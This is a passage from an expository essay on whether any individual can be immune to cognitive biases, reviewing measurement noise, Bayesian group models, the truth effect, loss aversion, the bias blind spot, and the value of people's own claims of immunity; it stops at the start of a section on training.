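Exceptions to a theory matter less when they are rare. Rouder and Haaf would consider a theory a considerable success if it held for all but a handful of very unusual people. Kahneman and Tversky's theory has far more exceptions than that, so its defenders need to say what evidence would persuade them that it was wrong.

One such result would be that resemblance doesn't predict the errors. Costello and Watts offer a rival explanation: people reason according to probability theory, but their estimates contain random error. Suppose that a man's estimates of two probabilities are each typically off by 10 percentage points. If the true values are 5 points apart, he will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If they are 40 points apart, he will do so less than 1% of the time. So random error alone can make conjunction errors common for some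 pairs and rare for others. It can't easily explain error rates above 50%, the subject of their paper, because simple random error never makes the wrong order more common than the right one.

The two explanations make different predictions. If errors depended only on how close the two probabilities were, so that resemblance made no difference between equally close pairs, the representativeness heuristic would not explain the errors. An immune person would then just be someone whose estimates were less noisy.

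The idea that fast intuition goes wrong and slow thinking corrects it has a different weakness, which is that it can explain any answer a person gives. If she makes the error, her slow thinking failed to catch it, and if she doesn't, either her slow thinking caught it or her intuition was good to begin with. Testing the idea requires a separate way of finding out what her intuition suggested. The two-response experiments provide one, and their results count against the view that people generally avoid these errors by correcting a wrong first thought.

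The individual most damaging to the theory would be someone who shares the usual stereotypes and agrees that Linda looks more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This person would have to give the right answer immediately, under time pressure, on dozens of unfamiliar problems, without leaning toward the wrong one. That would show that a normal mind can judge resemblance well without ever using it to judge probability. It would refute the capacity claim, although representativeness could still explain why most other people get the problem wrong.

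## How many people show no bias when they are tested?

To find immune people, researchers have to test each person individually, and every such measurement contains error. Someone may score zero because they have no bias or because the test happened to miss their bias. Researchers therefore can't treat the number of people who score zero as the number who are immune.

A person's observed effect is the bias she shows in a test of limited length, and her true effect is the bias she would show if the test went on forever. Rouder and Haaf calculate how far apart these can be in the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. The Stroop effect is a delay rather than a mistaken judgement, but the same reasoning applies to any bias.

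### How much noise a test contains

A person's response times in this task vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds. Averaging 100 trials reduces the typical error to 200/√100, or 20 milliseconds. But the Stroop effect is the difference between two averages, one for words that match the ink and one for words that don't, and both contain error. The typical error in the difference is

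20 × √2 ≈ 28 milliseconds.

The average Stroop effect is around 50 milliseconds. If everyone's true effect were exactly 50 milliseconds, their observed effects would still scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 28, so about 4% of people would score below zero. They would seem to be faster when the word and the ink disagree, even though they are actually slower.

Rouder and Haaf show results from two real experiments. In one, 264 people did about 100 trials of each kind, and four showed a reversed effect. If everyone's true effect were 50 milliseconds, we would expect noise to produce about ten. In the other, 121 people did only about 50 trials of each kind, which raises the error to 40 milliseconds. Nine showed a reversed effect, where noise should produce about 13. Neither experiment gives us reason to think that anyone's true effect is reversed.

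But noise can hide real differences. In *Some do and some don't?*, Haaf and Rouder (2019) imagine a true effect that averages 50 milliseconds across people, with a standard deviation of 30. If true effects followed a bell curve, about 5% of people really would be faster when the word and the ink disagree. So a handful of reversed scores could come from noise or from people whose true effect is reversed, and we need a way to tell which.

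### Comparing descriptions of the whole group

Most people's scores are too noisy to judge individually, so Rouder and Haaf compare four descriptions of everyone's true effects.

- **No effect.** The true effect is zero for everybody.
- **Common effect.** Everybody has the same true effect, and all the differences between their scores are noise.
- **All positive.** People's true effects differ in size, but everybody's is above zero.
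- **Unconstrained.** People's true effects differ, and some may be below zero.

The person claim, that everyone leans in the predicted direction, is true if the all-positive description is right or if everyone has the same effect in that direction. If the unconstrained description does much better, the claim is probably false.

The unconstrained description can fit any scores that the all-positive one can, so choosing whichever fits best would be unfair. Rouder and Haaf instead compare how probable each description made the actual scores in advance. The unconstrained description allows for results in which many people are reversed, so it makes every other result a little less probable. If few people turn out to be reversed, the all-positive description will have made the scores more probable. The ratio between the two probabilities is called a Bayes factor.

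For the 121 people in the smaller Stroop experiment, the all-positive description predicted the data 6.4 times better than the unconstrained one and 6.9 times better than the common-effect one. That is moderate evidence that everybody has a Stroop effect, and that some people's are larger than others'. The figures depend on the effects expected beforehand, and fell to 4.7 and 1.7 when Rouder and Haaf assumed that effects would be larger and more varied.

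In their 2019 paper, the same pair analysed several Stroop experiments and concluded that everyone has a positive effect. They could get some people to show no effect only under very specific circumstances. So the Stroop effect, like the startle reflex, probably occurs in everyone.

The method also gives better estimates for individuals by taking the whole group's scores into account. Suppose a man scores −10 milliseconds and the average is 50, with a standard deviation of 30 for true effects and 28 for measurement error. True effects as low as −10 are rare in this group, so chance probably lowered his score. The best estimate of his true effect is about 18 milliseconds, nearly halfway back to the average.

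These methods work well only with a lot of data from each person. Rouder and Haaf recommend at least 100 trials per person in each condition. With fewer, the common-effect description may fit best only because the test is too imprecise to show how people differ.

### Does everyone believe repeated statements more?

Schnuerch and colleagues, including Rouder, used this method in their 2021 study of the truth effect. They reanalysed eight earlier experiments, with 1,105 people and 38,904 judgements. In a typical experiment, people first read trivia statements, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon", and sorted them by topic or rated how interesting they were. Later they judged how likely each statement in a longer list was to be true. Half of these statements were new. A person's truth effect is their average rating of repeated statements minus their average rating of new ones.

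That makes about 35 judgements per person, or fewer than 18 of each kind. On a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), a person's ratings vary by about 0.5 from one statement to the next, so the error in that person's measured truth effect is about 0.17. The researchers expected an average effect of around 0.25. If everyone's true effect were 0.25, about 7% of people would still seem to become more doubtful with repetition, purely because of noise.

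In five of the eight experiments, the unconstrained description did at least 1,000 times better than any other. Noise could not explain all the low scores, so the team concluded that some people really found repeated statements less believable. In the other three experiments the common effect did best, though only barely in one. Two of these three had a week's delay before the judgements, which may have made people more alike, but one of those two was also rather small.

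The researchers could not identify most of the doubters. They classified a person only if the odds were at least 3 to 1 that the person's true effect was positive, or at least 3 to 1 that it was negative. In the five experiments with strong evidence of doubters, they classified 69% of people as having a positive effect and 1.3% as having a negative one, and left 29% unclassified. In one of the five, they could not identify any doubters, yet they estimated that doubters made up about 20% of the population. They warned that this estimate depended on their assumptions.

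We can know that such people exist without knowing who they are, just as we can count 200 votes for the losing candidate in a secret ballot without knowing who cast them. In the truth-effect experiments, the evidence was that people's scores varied more than noise could explain, although any single low score might have been noise.

### Doubters, or people who are unaffected?

Later research suggests that the doubters were mostly people on whom repetition has little or no effect. The 2021 analysis did not include a model in which some people have a truth effect and the rest have none. A bell curve wide enough to include many people near zero also extends below zero, so the analysis may have found doubters when there were none.

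Schnuerch and Rouder (2026), in *Assessing qualitative individual differences with Bayesian hierarchical latent-mixture models*, offer a method that avoids this problem. It sorts people into up to three groups, whose true effects are positive, zero or negative, and tests which groups are needed to account for the data. Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch, in *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, applied this kind of model to two data sets and needed only the positive and zero groups.

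In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, a separate team, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2026), tested 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the United Kingdom, each in five sessions spread over 33 days. Each participant made 200 judgements, for a total of 108,600. Many participants' truth effects stayed small or close to zero throughout, and relatively few people had large ones. The researchers found no evidence that repetition meaningfully reduced anyone's belief.

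Schnuerch now seems to accept this. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) reports that people tend to show either a positive effect or none, and that nobody shows a truly negative one. If that is right, the doubters are unlike left-handers, who have a real preference in the opposite direction. But the claim that everyone shows the effect is still false, because some people show none.

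These people are the best candidates for immunity so far. They have no brain damage, they are fairly numerous, and their scores stayed low for a month. Zajdler and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to belong to the group with a truth effect. The researchers' explanation is that such people process a statement more deeply the first time, which makes it easier to process the second time, and people tend to mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

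The unaffected people may also read differently. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe an experiment in which one group judged whether each statement was true when they first saw it, while another group sorted the statements by topic. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.29 among the people who sorted the statements, but only 0.02 among those who judged them. In experiments of this kind, the average effect also vanishes among people who judge the statements. So asking "is this true?" on first reading seems to protect almost everyone. Perhaps the unaffected people ask themselves that question without a prompt, though none of these experiments tested this.

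### Seventeen biases in 845 Americans

Most people who are free of one bias have several others. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, gave 845 American adults the same tests for 17 biases twice, about three years apart. The biases included loss aversion, three kinds of overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy. The median person showed 10 of the 17, and about 95% of people showed at least six. Nobody showed all 17.

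These figures depend heavily on what counts as showing a bias, because most biases come in degrees. Suppose we ask people how many quiz questions they got right, and call everyone who guesses too high overconfident. A woman with no tendency either way will guess too high nearly half the time. If we tested her for 17 biases by the same rule, she would seem to have about eight even if she had none. If we counted only errors in the predicted direction that were larger than a typical amount of noise, she would seem to have about three.

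The number 10 therefore depends on the cut-offs as well as the people. The 27-country study of ten biases used different questions and found an average of just over three, so neither figure is a definitive count of the biases people have.

The differences between people are also harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the 845 Americans were all alike, and each had a 10 in 17 chance of showing any given bias on the day of the test, regardless of which others they showed. The typical person would then show 10 biases, with a standard deviation of two. About 4% would show six or fewer, and the chance that anybody showed all 17 would be only one in ten. Stango and Zinman found almost exactly this spread, with a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean.

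So the counts alone can't show that some people are less biased than others. Better evidence is that people tended to show the same biases when Stango and Zinman retested them three years later, and that people with one bias were somewhat more likely to have others. We wouldn't expect either pattern if everyone were equally prone to each bias and their results differed only by chance.

The 845 people in the sample are those, of 2,103 invited, who completed all four parts of the survey over three years, so they may be more patient or conscientious than other Americans. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical, though Stango and Zinman cite evidence that paying people according to their answers often makes little difference.

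### Free of loss aversion, but not rational

Loss aversion is the clearest example of how people can lack a bias and still not reason well. In 2025 the economists Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer published measurements of it from surveys in which a representative sample of Americans made choices with real money at stake. Experts had predicted that 70% to 90% of people would be loss averse, but about half of those surveyed were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than equal gains.

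Many of these people accepted bets that lost money on average, such as a coin toss that pays $90 on heads and costs $100 on tails, for an average loss of $5. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally would turn this bet down, and so would someone who is loss averse. A person who accepts it gives more weight to gains than to losses. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to say that they had gambled recently and had suffered a financial shock.

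All of them would appear unbiased on a test designed only to detect loss aversion. The people who are really free of bias about losses are those whose loss-aversion number, λ, is close to 1. Nobody's λ will be exactly 1, so the number of immune people again depends on a cut-off, such as counting everyone between 0.9 and 1.1.

Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was *more* common among people who did well on tests of cognitive ability. Stango and Zinman found the same, and also that these people were more likely to avoid options with unknown odds. This may explain why the experts guessed so badly. Much of the earlier evidence came from university students, who score higher on such tests than the average American, so the objection that Western students are unusual applies even within the United States.

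These results refute the person claim for loss aversion and cast doubt on the population claim. If half of Americans are loss averse and the other half lean the opposite way, the average American may be barely loss averse.

Some people come close to the standard economic ideal. In 2010 Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper analysed three experiments, two in Switzerland and one in China, in which people chose repeatedly between gambles for real money. About 80% of the participants distorted probabilities roughly as prospect theory predicts, for example by treating small chances as larger than they were. The other 20% barely distorted them, and chose more or less as if they were calculating expected value.

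Such a person would not show the certainty effect. In both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds, she would choose the chance of 4,000 because it is worth more on average (3,200 against 3,000, and 800 against 750). Bruhin's team had enough choices from each person to place almost everyone confidently in one group or the other, whereas Schnuerch's team had to leave 29% of people undecided.

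So perhaps one person in five is close to immune to this family of biases. But the experiments don't show whether the same people would overrate their own knowledge or get the Linda problem wrong.

### Does ability protect people?

Intelligent people do better on some of these tests. Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students, and 121 committed the conjunction fallacy. The other 29 had scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, a substantial difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The SAT is the American university entrance test, and its maximum score was then 1,600.

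In 2008, however, the same two researchers reported that many biases had little or no connection with ability, including anchoring, framing effects and base-rate neglect. The same was true of the conjunction fallacy when different people saw each version of the question. Ability did help with some other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe.

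Stanovich and West explained the pattern by identifying what a person needs to avoid an error. She has to know the relevant rule, notice that her first answer might break it, and have enough mental capacity to work out a better one. Intelligence mostly helps with working out the better answer. If she sees nothing in the question to make her doubt her first answer, she never gets that far, however intelligent she is. That fits the finding that people who like to think hard resist framing only when they see both versions of a problem.

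Stango and Zinman found that people with better cognitive skills tended to be less biased, but the link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.25 between skills and each bias. If skills and biases both follow bell curves, someone with above-average skills has about a 58% chance of being less biased than average on a typical test, compared with 50% for a person picked at random. Education predicted bias even less well, since biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups.

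Cognitive ability may not help people resist the truth effect at all. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) reviews earlier research, including a set of large experiments that found no link between the effect and either cognitive ability or scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test that includes the bat-and-ball problem.

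### Does resisting one bias mean resisting others?

If people who resist one bias tended to resist them all, we could look for a generally immune type of person. Intelligence works a bit like that, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists can summarise much of the pattern with a single number.

Stango and Zinman looked for a single number of this kind for biases and did not find one. The average correlation between two biases was 0.13. By the same reasoning as before, someone less prone than average to one bias has about a 54% chance of being less prone than average to another. Within groups of similar biases, such as the three kinds of overconfidence, the average correlation was 0.25. When they combined all 17 biases with 12 other measures, including patience, personality and cognitive skills, they needed eight factors to summarise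 the results. The cognitive skills all fell under one factor, while the biases were spread over several.

This makes general immunity very unlikely. Suppose 20% of people are immune to each of five biases, as Bruhin's results might suggest for one of them. If the five were unrelated, only one person in 3,125 would be immune to all of them. A correlation of 0.13 between each pair would raise that share to about one in 500, but it would shrink with each bias added.

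### How reliable are short tests?

Weak correlations can also result from noisy tests. If scores on a test of anchoring and a test of framing are mostly noise, they will hardly correlate even if the same people are prone to both biases. Stango and Zinman used their two rounds of testing to account for this, but many studies test people only once.

Reliability is the correlation we would get if the same people took the same test twice and nothing about them had changed. Zajdler and Schnuerch use a formula that shows what it depends on:

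reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L).

Here L is the number of trials per person in each condition, and γ is the amount by which people truly differ, divided by the amount by which one person's answers vary from trial to trial. A short test is enough when γ is high, but the test has to be very long when people are similar and answer erratically, which makes γ low.

The table shows how many trials each person needs in each condition, calculated with the formula. A reliability of 0.9 is a common standard for making decisions about individuals.

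| Kind of test | γ | Trials for reliability of 0.75 | Trials for reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Stroop task | 0.10 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Typical truth-effect experiment | 0.41 | about 36 | about 107 |
| Best truth-effect experiment | 0.81 | about 9 | about 27 |

Zajdler and Schnuerch calculated the reliability of truth-effect experiments from 22 reports. The median was 0.62. Someone who scores two standard deviations below average on a test with that reliability would, on average, score only about 1.2 below if she took it again. So the people who look most immune on one test will usually look less immune on the next.

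In one experiment that tested the same people repeatedly, γ also depended on timing, falling from 0.54 when they judged the statements immediately to 0.04 a month later. Each participant's answers still varied just as much, but the true differences between participants had almost disappeared.

Calio and colleagues saw the effect of this in their own data. In one experiment, 166 people took two truth-effect tests about a week apart, each with 20 repeated statements and 20 new ones. A person's score on the first test barely predicted their score on the second. The researchers could not tell whether people's underlying susceptibility had changed or the tests were too noisy, but thought noise was more likely.

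Hedge (2021), in *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, a reply to Rouder and Haaf, agrees that it is worth asking whether everyone has an effect. But he argues that researchers who use statistical models to answer this question still have to check that their measurements are reliable. Asking people how biased they are is no substitute for testing them, because *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* reports that people's predictions of their own truth effect were not significantly related to their scores.

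Most of the classic demonstrations are far shorter than any of these tests. For example, a student who answers the Linda problem once completes only one trial.

Even a long test may not show that a particular person is immune. The participants in the 33-day study made 200 judgements each. If their ratings were as noisy as those in other experiments, the error in each person's overall score was about 0.07, so a participant who scored exactly zero could easily have a true effect of 0.1. That is close to half the average effect that Schnuerch's team expected. To be reasonably confident that this participant's true effect was below 0.05, the researchers would have needed about 1,600 judgements from them.

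## What is a person's own claim to be immune worth as evidence?

Testing whether repetition affects a person's judgement can take 1,600 trials, so it would be much easier to ask them. Most people have some idea of how biased they are. Psychologists have compared these self-assessments with how biased people think others are and, in a few studies, with measured bias.

### Most people think they are less biased than others

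In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, including the self-serving bias, in which people take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they showed each bias, and how strongly the average American did, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

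Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked the next year's class of 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but did not disappear: on average, students rated their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85. Travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers there. Any one student could be right, but the students in a class can't, on average, be less biased than their classmates.

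The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, which is milder than claiming to be immune. A rating of 5 meant "somewhat", so the typical student admitted to having these biases but thought other people had them worse.

The students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, though the gap was small enough to be chance. People know when they are putting off an essay, and they eventually find out that they have missed a deadline. The airport travellers likewise claimed an advantage only on biases that independent raters had judged hard to notice in oneself. Those biases also tended to sound worse than the others, so vanity may explain part of the result.

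In another study, Pronin and her colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students there on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and predicted how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 19 expected a lower rating than they had given themselves. Fifty thought their own ratings were accurate, and ten thought they had been too modest. At most 46 of the 91 students could be in the better half, so at least 14 of the 60 who didn't expect a lower rating were wrong, although we can't tell which ones.

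These were small groups from one university and one airport. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the main studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after publishing their plans in advance. The average gap between self and others was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original. In the largest group, 621 Americans gave themselves 4.69 and the average American 6.48. Only 18% of them expected an objective measure to rate them lower than they had rated themselves. (That figure includes people who had never claimed to be better than average, so it isn't quite comparable with the original 24%.)

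The Americans also thought they were less prone than others to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, though this gap was about a third as large as the one for the biases. The original study found no such gap, probably because it was too small to detect it.

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, looked at individuals as well as averages. They asked 661 Americans about 14 biases and found that 85.2% rated themselves as less biased than the average American by more than chance would easily explain. One person did the reverse, and the rest showed no clear difference. Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the study (Rea, 2015) was headlined *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot*. The results support the claim that the blind spot is common in the population, but not the headline's claim that every person has it.

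### Why people might think so

Pronin and her colleagues believed that people judge others by what they do and themselves by looking inward. A woman who sees the wheel of fortune stop at 65 might then guess that 45% of United Nations members are African. When asked whether the wheel influenced her, she might remember thinking about maps and newspaper stories but not about the wheel, and conclude that it had no effect. But she would have the same memories if the wheel had raised her guess by twenty points.

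A sense of being unbiased is therefore poor evidence of immunity to biases of this kind. It is better evidence in the Linda problem, where a person who sees both statements can notice that the wrong answer is tempting and check it against the conjunction rule.

In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff offer a simpler explanation, which they also apply to several other biases. People generally believe their own assessments are correct, and they process new information in ways that fit what they already believe. Someone who takes her own judgements to be correct will naturally see little bias in them.

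Part of the effect may come from the way researchers ask. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that participants usually read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate how biased the average person is. The description tells them that the average person is biased, so they say so, but it gives them much less information about themselves.

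If this is right, people should give others mostly high, similar ratings and vary more in how they rate themselves. Mandel's team found both patterns among 653 Canadians and Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, 74.4% rated others above the midpoint, while 49.6% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others for all 14 biases. After a second experiment, the researchers concluded that this explanation had more support than the idea that people look inward, or that people with large blind spots really are less biased.

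That weakens the usual interpretation of the surveys, but it can't be the full explanation. In one of Pronin's experiments, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter gave a high score to one student in each pair, chosen at random, and a low score to the other. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than the other student did. The students in those 15 pairs then saw both scores and both opinions, and read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on. On average, they still thought that their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 on a 7-point scale) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57).

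### Are the people who claim to be less biased right?

In 2012 West, Stanovich and their colleague Russell Meserve tested whether people who claim to be unusually free of bias are correct, using classic biases such as base-rate neglect and anchoring. According to Mandel and colleagues, people showed a blind spot for every bias in the study, and those who did better on tests of cognitive ability tended to have *larger* blind spots. When the researchers measured the biases themselves, people who claimed to be less prone to a bias such as anchoring were generally no less prone to it.

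*The New Yorker* covered this research in an article titled "Why smart people are stupid". A comment on LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objects that West's team had noted that people with higher ability were *less* biased in most earlier research. The team argued that intelligence did not shrink the blind spot. It doesn't reliably enlarge it either, since Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test had slightly smaller blind spots.

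Scopelliti's team also gave 100 people a set of decision-making tests, which measured their resistance to framing, their calibration and their use of probability rules, among other skills. The size of a person's blind spot had little to do with these skills. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of that size. People's opinions of their own bias were stable, however. When 83 people answered the questions about bias again eight days later, the correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.80.

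### Predicting one's own truth effect

*People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, by Simone Mattavelli, Jérémy Béna, Olivier Corneille and Christian Unkelbach, makes the most direct comparison of prediction and performance. They avoided the problem Mandel's team had identified by not describing the truth effect to participants.

In the first experiment, 130 people in the United States imagined a study in which they read 20 statements and then judged whether each of those and 20 new ones was true. They estimated what percentage of the repeated and of the new statements they would call true, and did the same for another participant. On average, they expected people to call 57.8% of the repeated statements true and 47.2% of the new ones, so people have some idea that repetition affects belief.

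They also expected repetition to affect the other participant slightly more than themselves, but the difference was not clear enough to meet the researchers' standard. A second experiment with another 130 people used absurd statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square". They expected repetition to make no difference overall, and the gap between their expectations for themselves and for the other participant again narrowly missed the standard.

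The third experiment compared people's predictions with their behaviour. Participants made the same kind of predictions about ordinary trivia statements. Two days later, they read 20 new trivia statements, then judged 40 statements, including those 20, as true or false. The delay made the predictions less likely to change the effect. Of the 270 people who began, 203 completed both parts.

Participants expected repetition to affect other people more than themselves, and this time the difference was clear. Asked about themselves, 45% predicted that they would believe repeated statements more, 37% predicted no effect, and 18% predicted that they would believe them less. In the real test, repetition increased belief more than people had predicted for either themselves or others.

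They seemed to underestimate it more for themselves than for others. The gap between prediction and result was 0.41 standard deviations for themselves and 0.31 for others. But this difference was less secure, because it no longer met the researchers' standard when they compared each participant with another one picked at random instead of with the average of everyone else.

The researchers pooled the three experiments and compared only the first prediction each of the 463 people made, in case people had deliberately lowered their own prediction after making one for somebody else, or raised the other person's to make themselves look good. People who began with themselves predicted a truth effect of 4 percentage points, and those who began with another participant predicted 13. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the difference is large.

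People's predictions of their own truth effect had a correlation of just 0.05 with the effect they went on to show, which is the most important result for judging anyone's claim to be immune. If both follow bell curves, someone who predicts a below-average effect has about a 52% chance of showing one, compared with 50% if predictions were unrelated to results.

A correlation of 0.05 still leaves room for a weak relationship. With 203 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.19 would also fit the data, and the test was short enough for noise to hide part of any real relationship. People may therefore know a little about their own susceptibility. Repetition probably doesn't affect some people, but asking for volunteers would be a poor way to find them.

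### How much a claim should change our minds

A simple calculation shows how little such a claim can tell us. Suppose that 5% of people are immune to some bias, that 90% of the immune people say so, and that 60% of everyone else says so too. By Bayes' rule,

P(immune, given the claim) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%.

The claim raises the probability that the person is immune from 5% to about 7%. Suppose 95% of immune people pass a certain test, and 5% of other people pass it by luck. Passing would raise the probability from 5% to 50%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 people.

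| What we learn about a person | Immune people | Other people | Chance that the person is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Says she is immune | 450 | 5,700 | 7.3% |
| Says she is not immune | 50 | 3,800 | 1.3% |
| Passes the test | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Says she is immune and passes the test | about 428 | 285 | 60% |

(The last row assumes that, among people who aren't immune, those who claim to be are no better at passing the test than those who don't.)

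A person's claim to be immune is evidence only to the extent that immune people make it more often than others do. Here they make it 1.5 times as often but pass the test 19 times as often, so the claim is much weaker evidence than a pass. Inferring from the fact that 90% of immune people say they are immune that someone who says so probably is would be base-rate neglect, the same mistake that the Harvard staff and students made about the medical test.

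The numbers in the example are invented but reasonable. In Mattavelli's third experiment, 55% of people predicted that repetition would not make them believe a statement more, which is close to the example's 60%. The 90% may be too high, since people's predictions had little to do with their results. If immune people were no more likely than others to say they were immune, the claim would not be evidence of immunity.

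The result also depends on the starting figure of 5%. If 30% of people were immune, which is possible for some biases, a claim of immunity would raise the probability from 30% to 39%. A person who claims to be immune may then have a fair chance of being right, but mostly because immunity is common.

A claim to be immune is stronger evidence when people who aren't immune would find it hard to make. A weather forecaster who says she isn't overconfident gives us little evidence. If she also lists every day on which she forecast a 90% chance of rain, and it rained on 90% of them, we should believe her, but because of the list rather than her claim.

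### Does disagreeing prove the theory?

Someone who thinks she is immune may feel that no answer she gives will help her case. If she admits to a bias, she agrees with the psychologists, and if she denies it, they can say that her denial is an example of the bias blind spot. If both answers count in favour of a theory, asking people can't refute it.

Critics made the same complaint about Sigmund Freud. In his 1937 essay *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud reports the accusation that psychoanalysts play "heads I win, tails you lose", because they take a patient's agreement as proof that their interpretation is right and his disagreement as resistance to the truth. Popper thought that no behaviour could count against psychoanalysis because it could explain any behaviour.

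Freud replied that a patient's "yes" was no more conclusive than his "no", and that an analyst should look for indirect signs, such as new memories that fitted the interpretation. This is a reasonable answer, but the analyst also decided which memories fitted, so the theory still had no independent check.

Research on the blind spot has an independent check on people's claims about themselves, at least when psychologists measure the bias as well as asking about it. A person's score for the truth effect doesn't depend on whether the person marking the test believes in the theory. If Mattavelli's participants who predicted no effect had shown none, the researchers would have had to conclude that people know when they are immune.

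The objection is stronger against surveys that ask people only for their opinions. Pronin's airport survey shows that the travellers as a group rated themselves too favourably, but it gives no reason to think that any particular traveller was wrong.

Treating a denial as evidence of bias would also be a mistake. That would make sense only if biased people denied being biased more often than immune people did. In the example above, a denial slightly raises the chance that a person is immune. In Mattavelli's data, the size of a person's blind spot had a correlation of 0.01 with the person's actual truth effect, which suggests that a denial supports the theory no more than it undermines it. Answering a sceptic with "you would say that" treats her denial as confirmation, as critics accused Freud of doing, so it is better to offer her the test.

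### Exempting oneself from general results

People often accept a general finding but don't apply it to themselves or other individuals. In 1975 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida demonstrated this using an earlier experiment on helping, in which students sat in separate booths and took turns talking over an intercom. One of them, working for the researchers, pretended to have a seizure and begged for help. Only 4 of the 15 participants went to help at once, and 6 never left their booths.

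Nisbett and Borgida described the procedure to students at the University of Michigan and showed them short interviews with two people who had supposedly taken part. The interviews revealed nothing unusual about either person. Some of the students also learned that about three quarters of participants had not helped at once. They still guessed, like the other students, that both people had helped at once.

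A third group of students learned that the two people in the interviews had not helped, but didn't learn the overall results. Their guesses at those results were very accurate. Students readily generalized from two people to everyone, even though those who were given the overall results had not used them to judge the two people.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that students "quietly exempt themselves" from findings that surprise them. A reader who learns that 85% of students got the Linda problem wrong, and still puts her own chance of error at 10%, has done the same. Most people feel that they are different, so she needs better evidence than that feeling, such as a record of getting similar problems right.

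### When the doubters were right

Kahneman took this point too far in the same book, in a chapter on social priming, the idea that a reminder of something can change how people behave without their noticing. In a well-known 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", then walked down a corridor more slowly than the others.

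Kahneman knew that readers would doubt such results. He told them that "disbelief is not an option", that the main conclusions were true, and that "you must accept that they are true about you".

The evidence soon weakened. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the walking experiment with 120 students, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference in walking speed. In 2017 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and two colleagues concluded, in an analysis on Schimmack's blog, that the studies in Kahneman's chapter gave very weak support for its claims. Kahneman replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect the effects they were testing for. He still believed that priming could happen, but no longer thought its effects were as large and reliable as he had written.

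Small studies can mislead even when there are many of them. If each of ten studies has a 50% chance of finding a real effect, the chance that all ten find it is about one in a thousand, so a long run of successes suggests that researchers left their failures unpublished. Kahneman had particular reason to know the limits of small samples, since his first paper with Tversky was about psychologists who trusted them too much, and he pointed out the irony himself.

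So a reader who refused to believe that the word "wrinkle" would make her walk slowly had a better case than Kahneman. Her disbelief was not strong evidence, because people also disbelieve findings that are true. But the studies were weak too, and Kahneman was wrong to act as if she had no right to doubt them. The evidence for the classic biases is stronger. For example, Ruggeri's team found the certainty effect in all 19 countries where they looked for it.

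Kahneman's claim would have been too strong even if the priming studies had been sound. Bargh's team compared the average times of two groups of students, 8.28 and 7.30 seconds in the first version of the experiment. Like other between-subjects tests, this one could not show that the priming words had slowed any particular student, let alone that they would slow the reader.

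## Can training make a person immune?

Kahneman was not encouraging about people's chances of training themselves out of the common biases. Norman (2014), in *The Bias in researching cognitive bias*, quotes his view that fast intuition is "not readily educable" and that improving it takes a lot of effort.

Training could succeed in three ways, each harder than the last. It could reduce errors on the kind of problem it teaches, reduce errors on unfamiliar problems that test the same bias (which psychologists call transfer), or remove the bias for good, which would be immunity. Most studies measure the first, and a few measure the second. To measure the third, researchers would have to follow individuals for years.

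### Warnings

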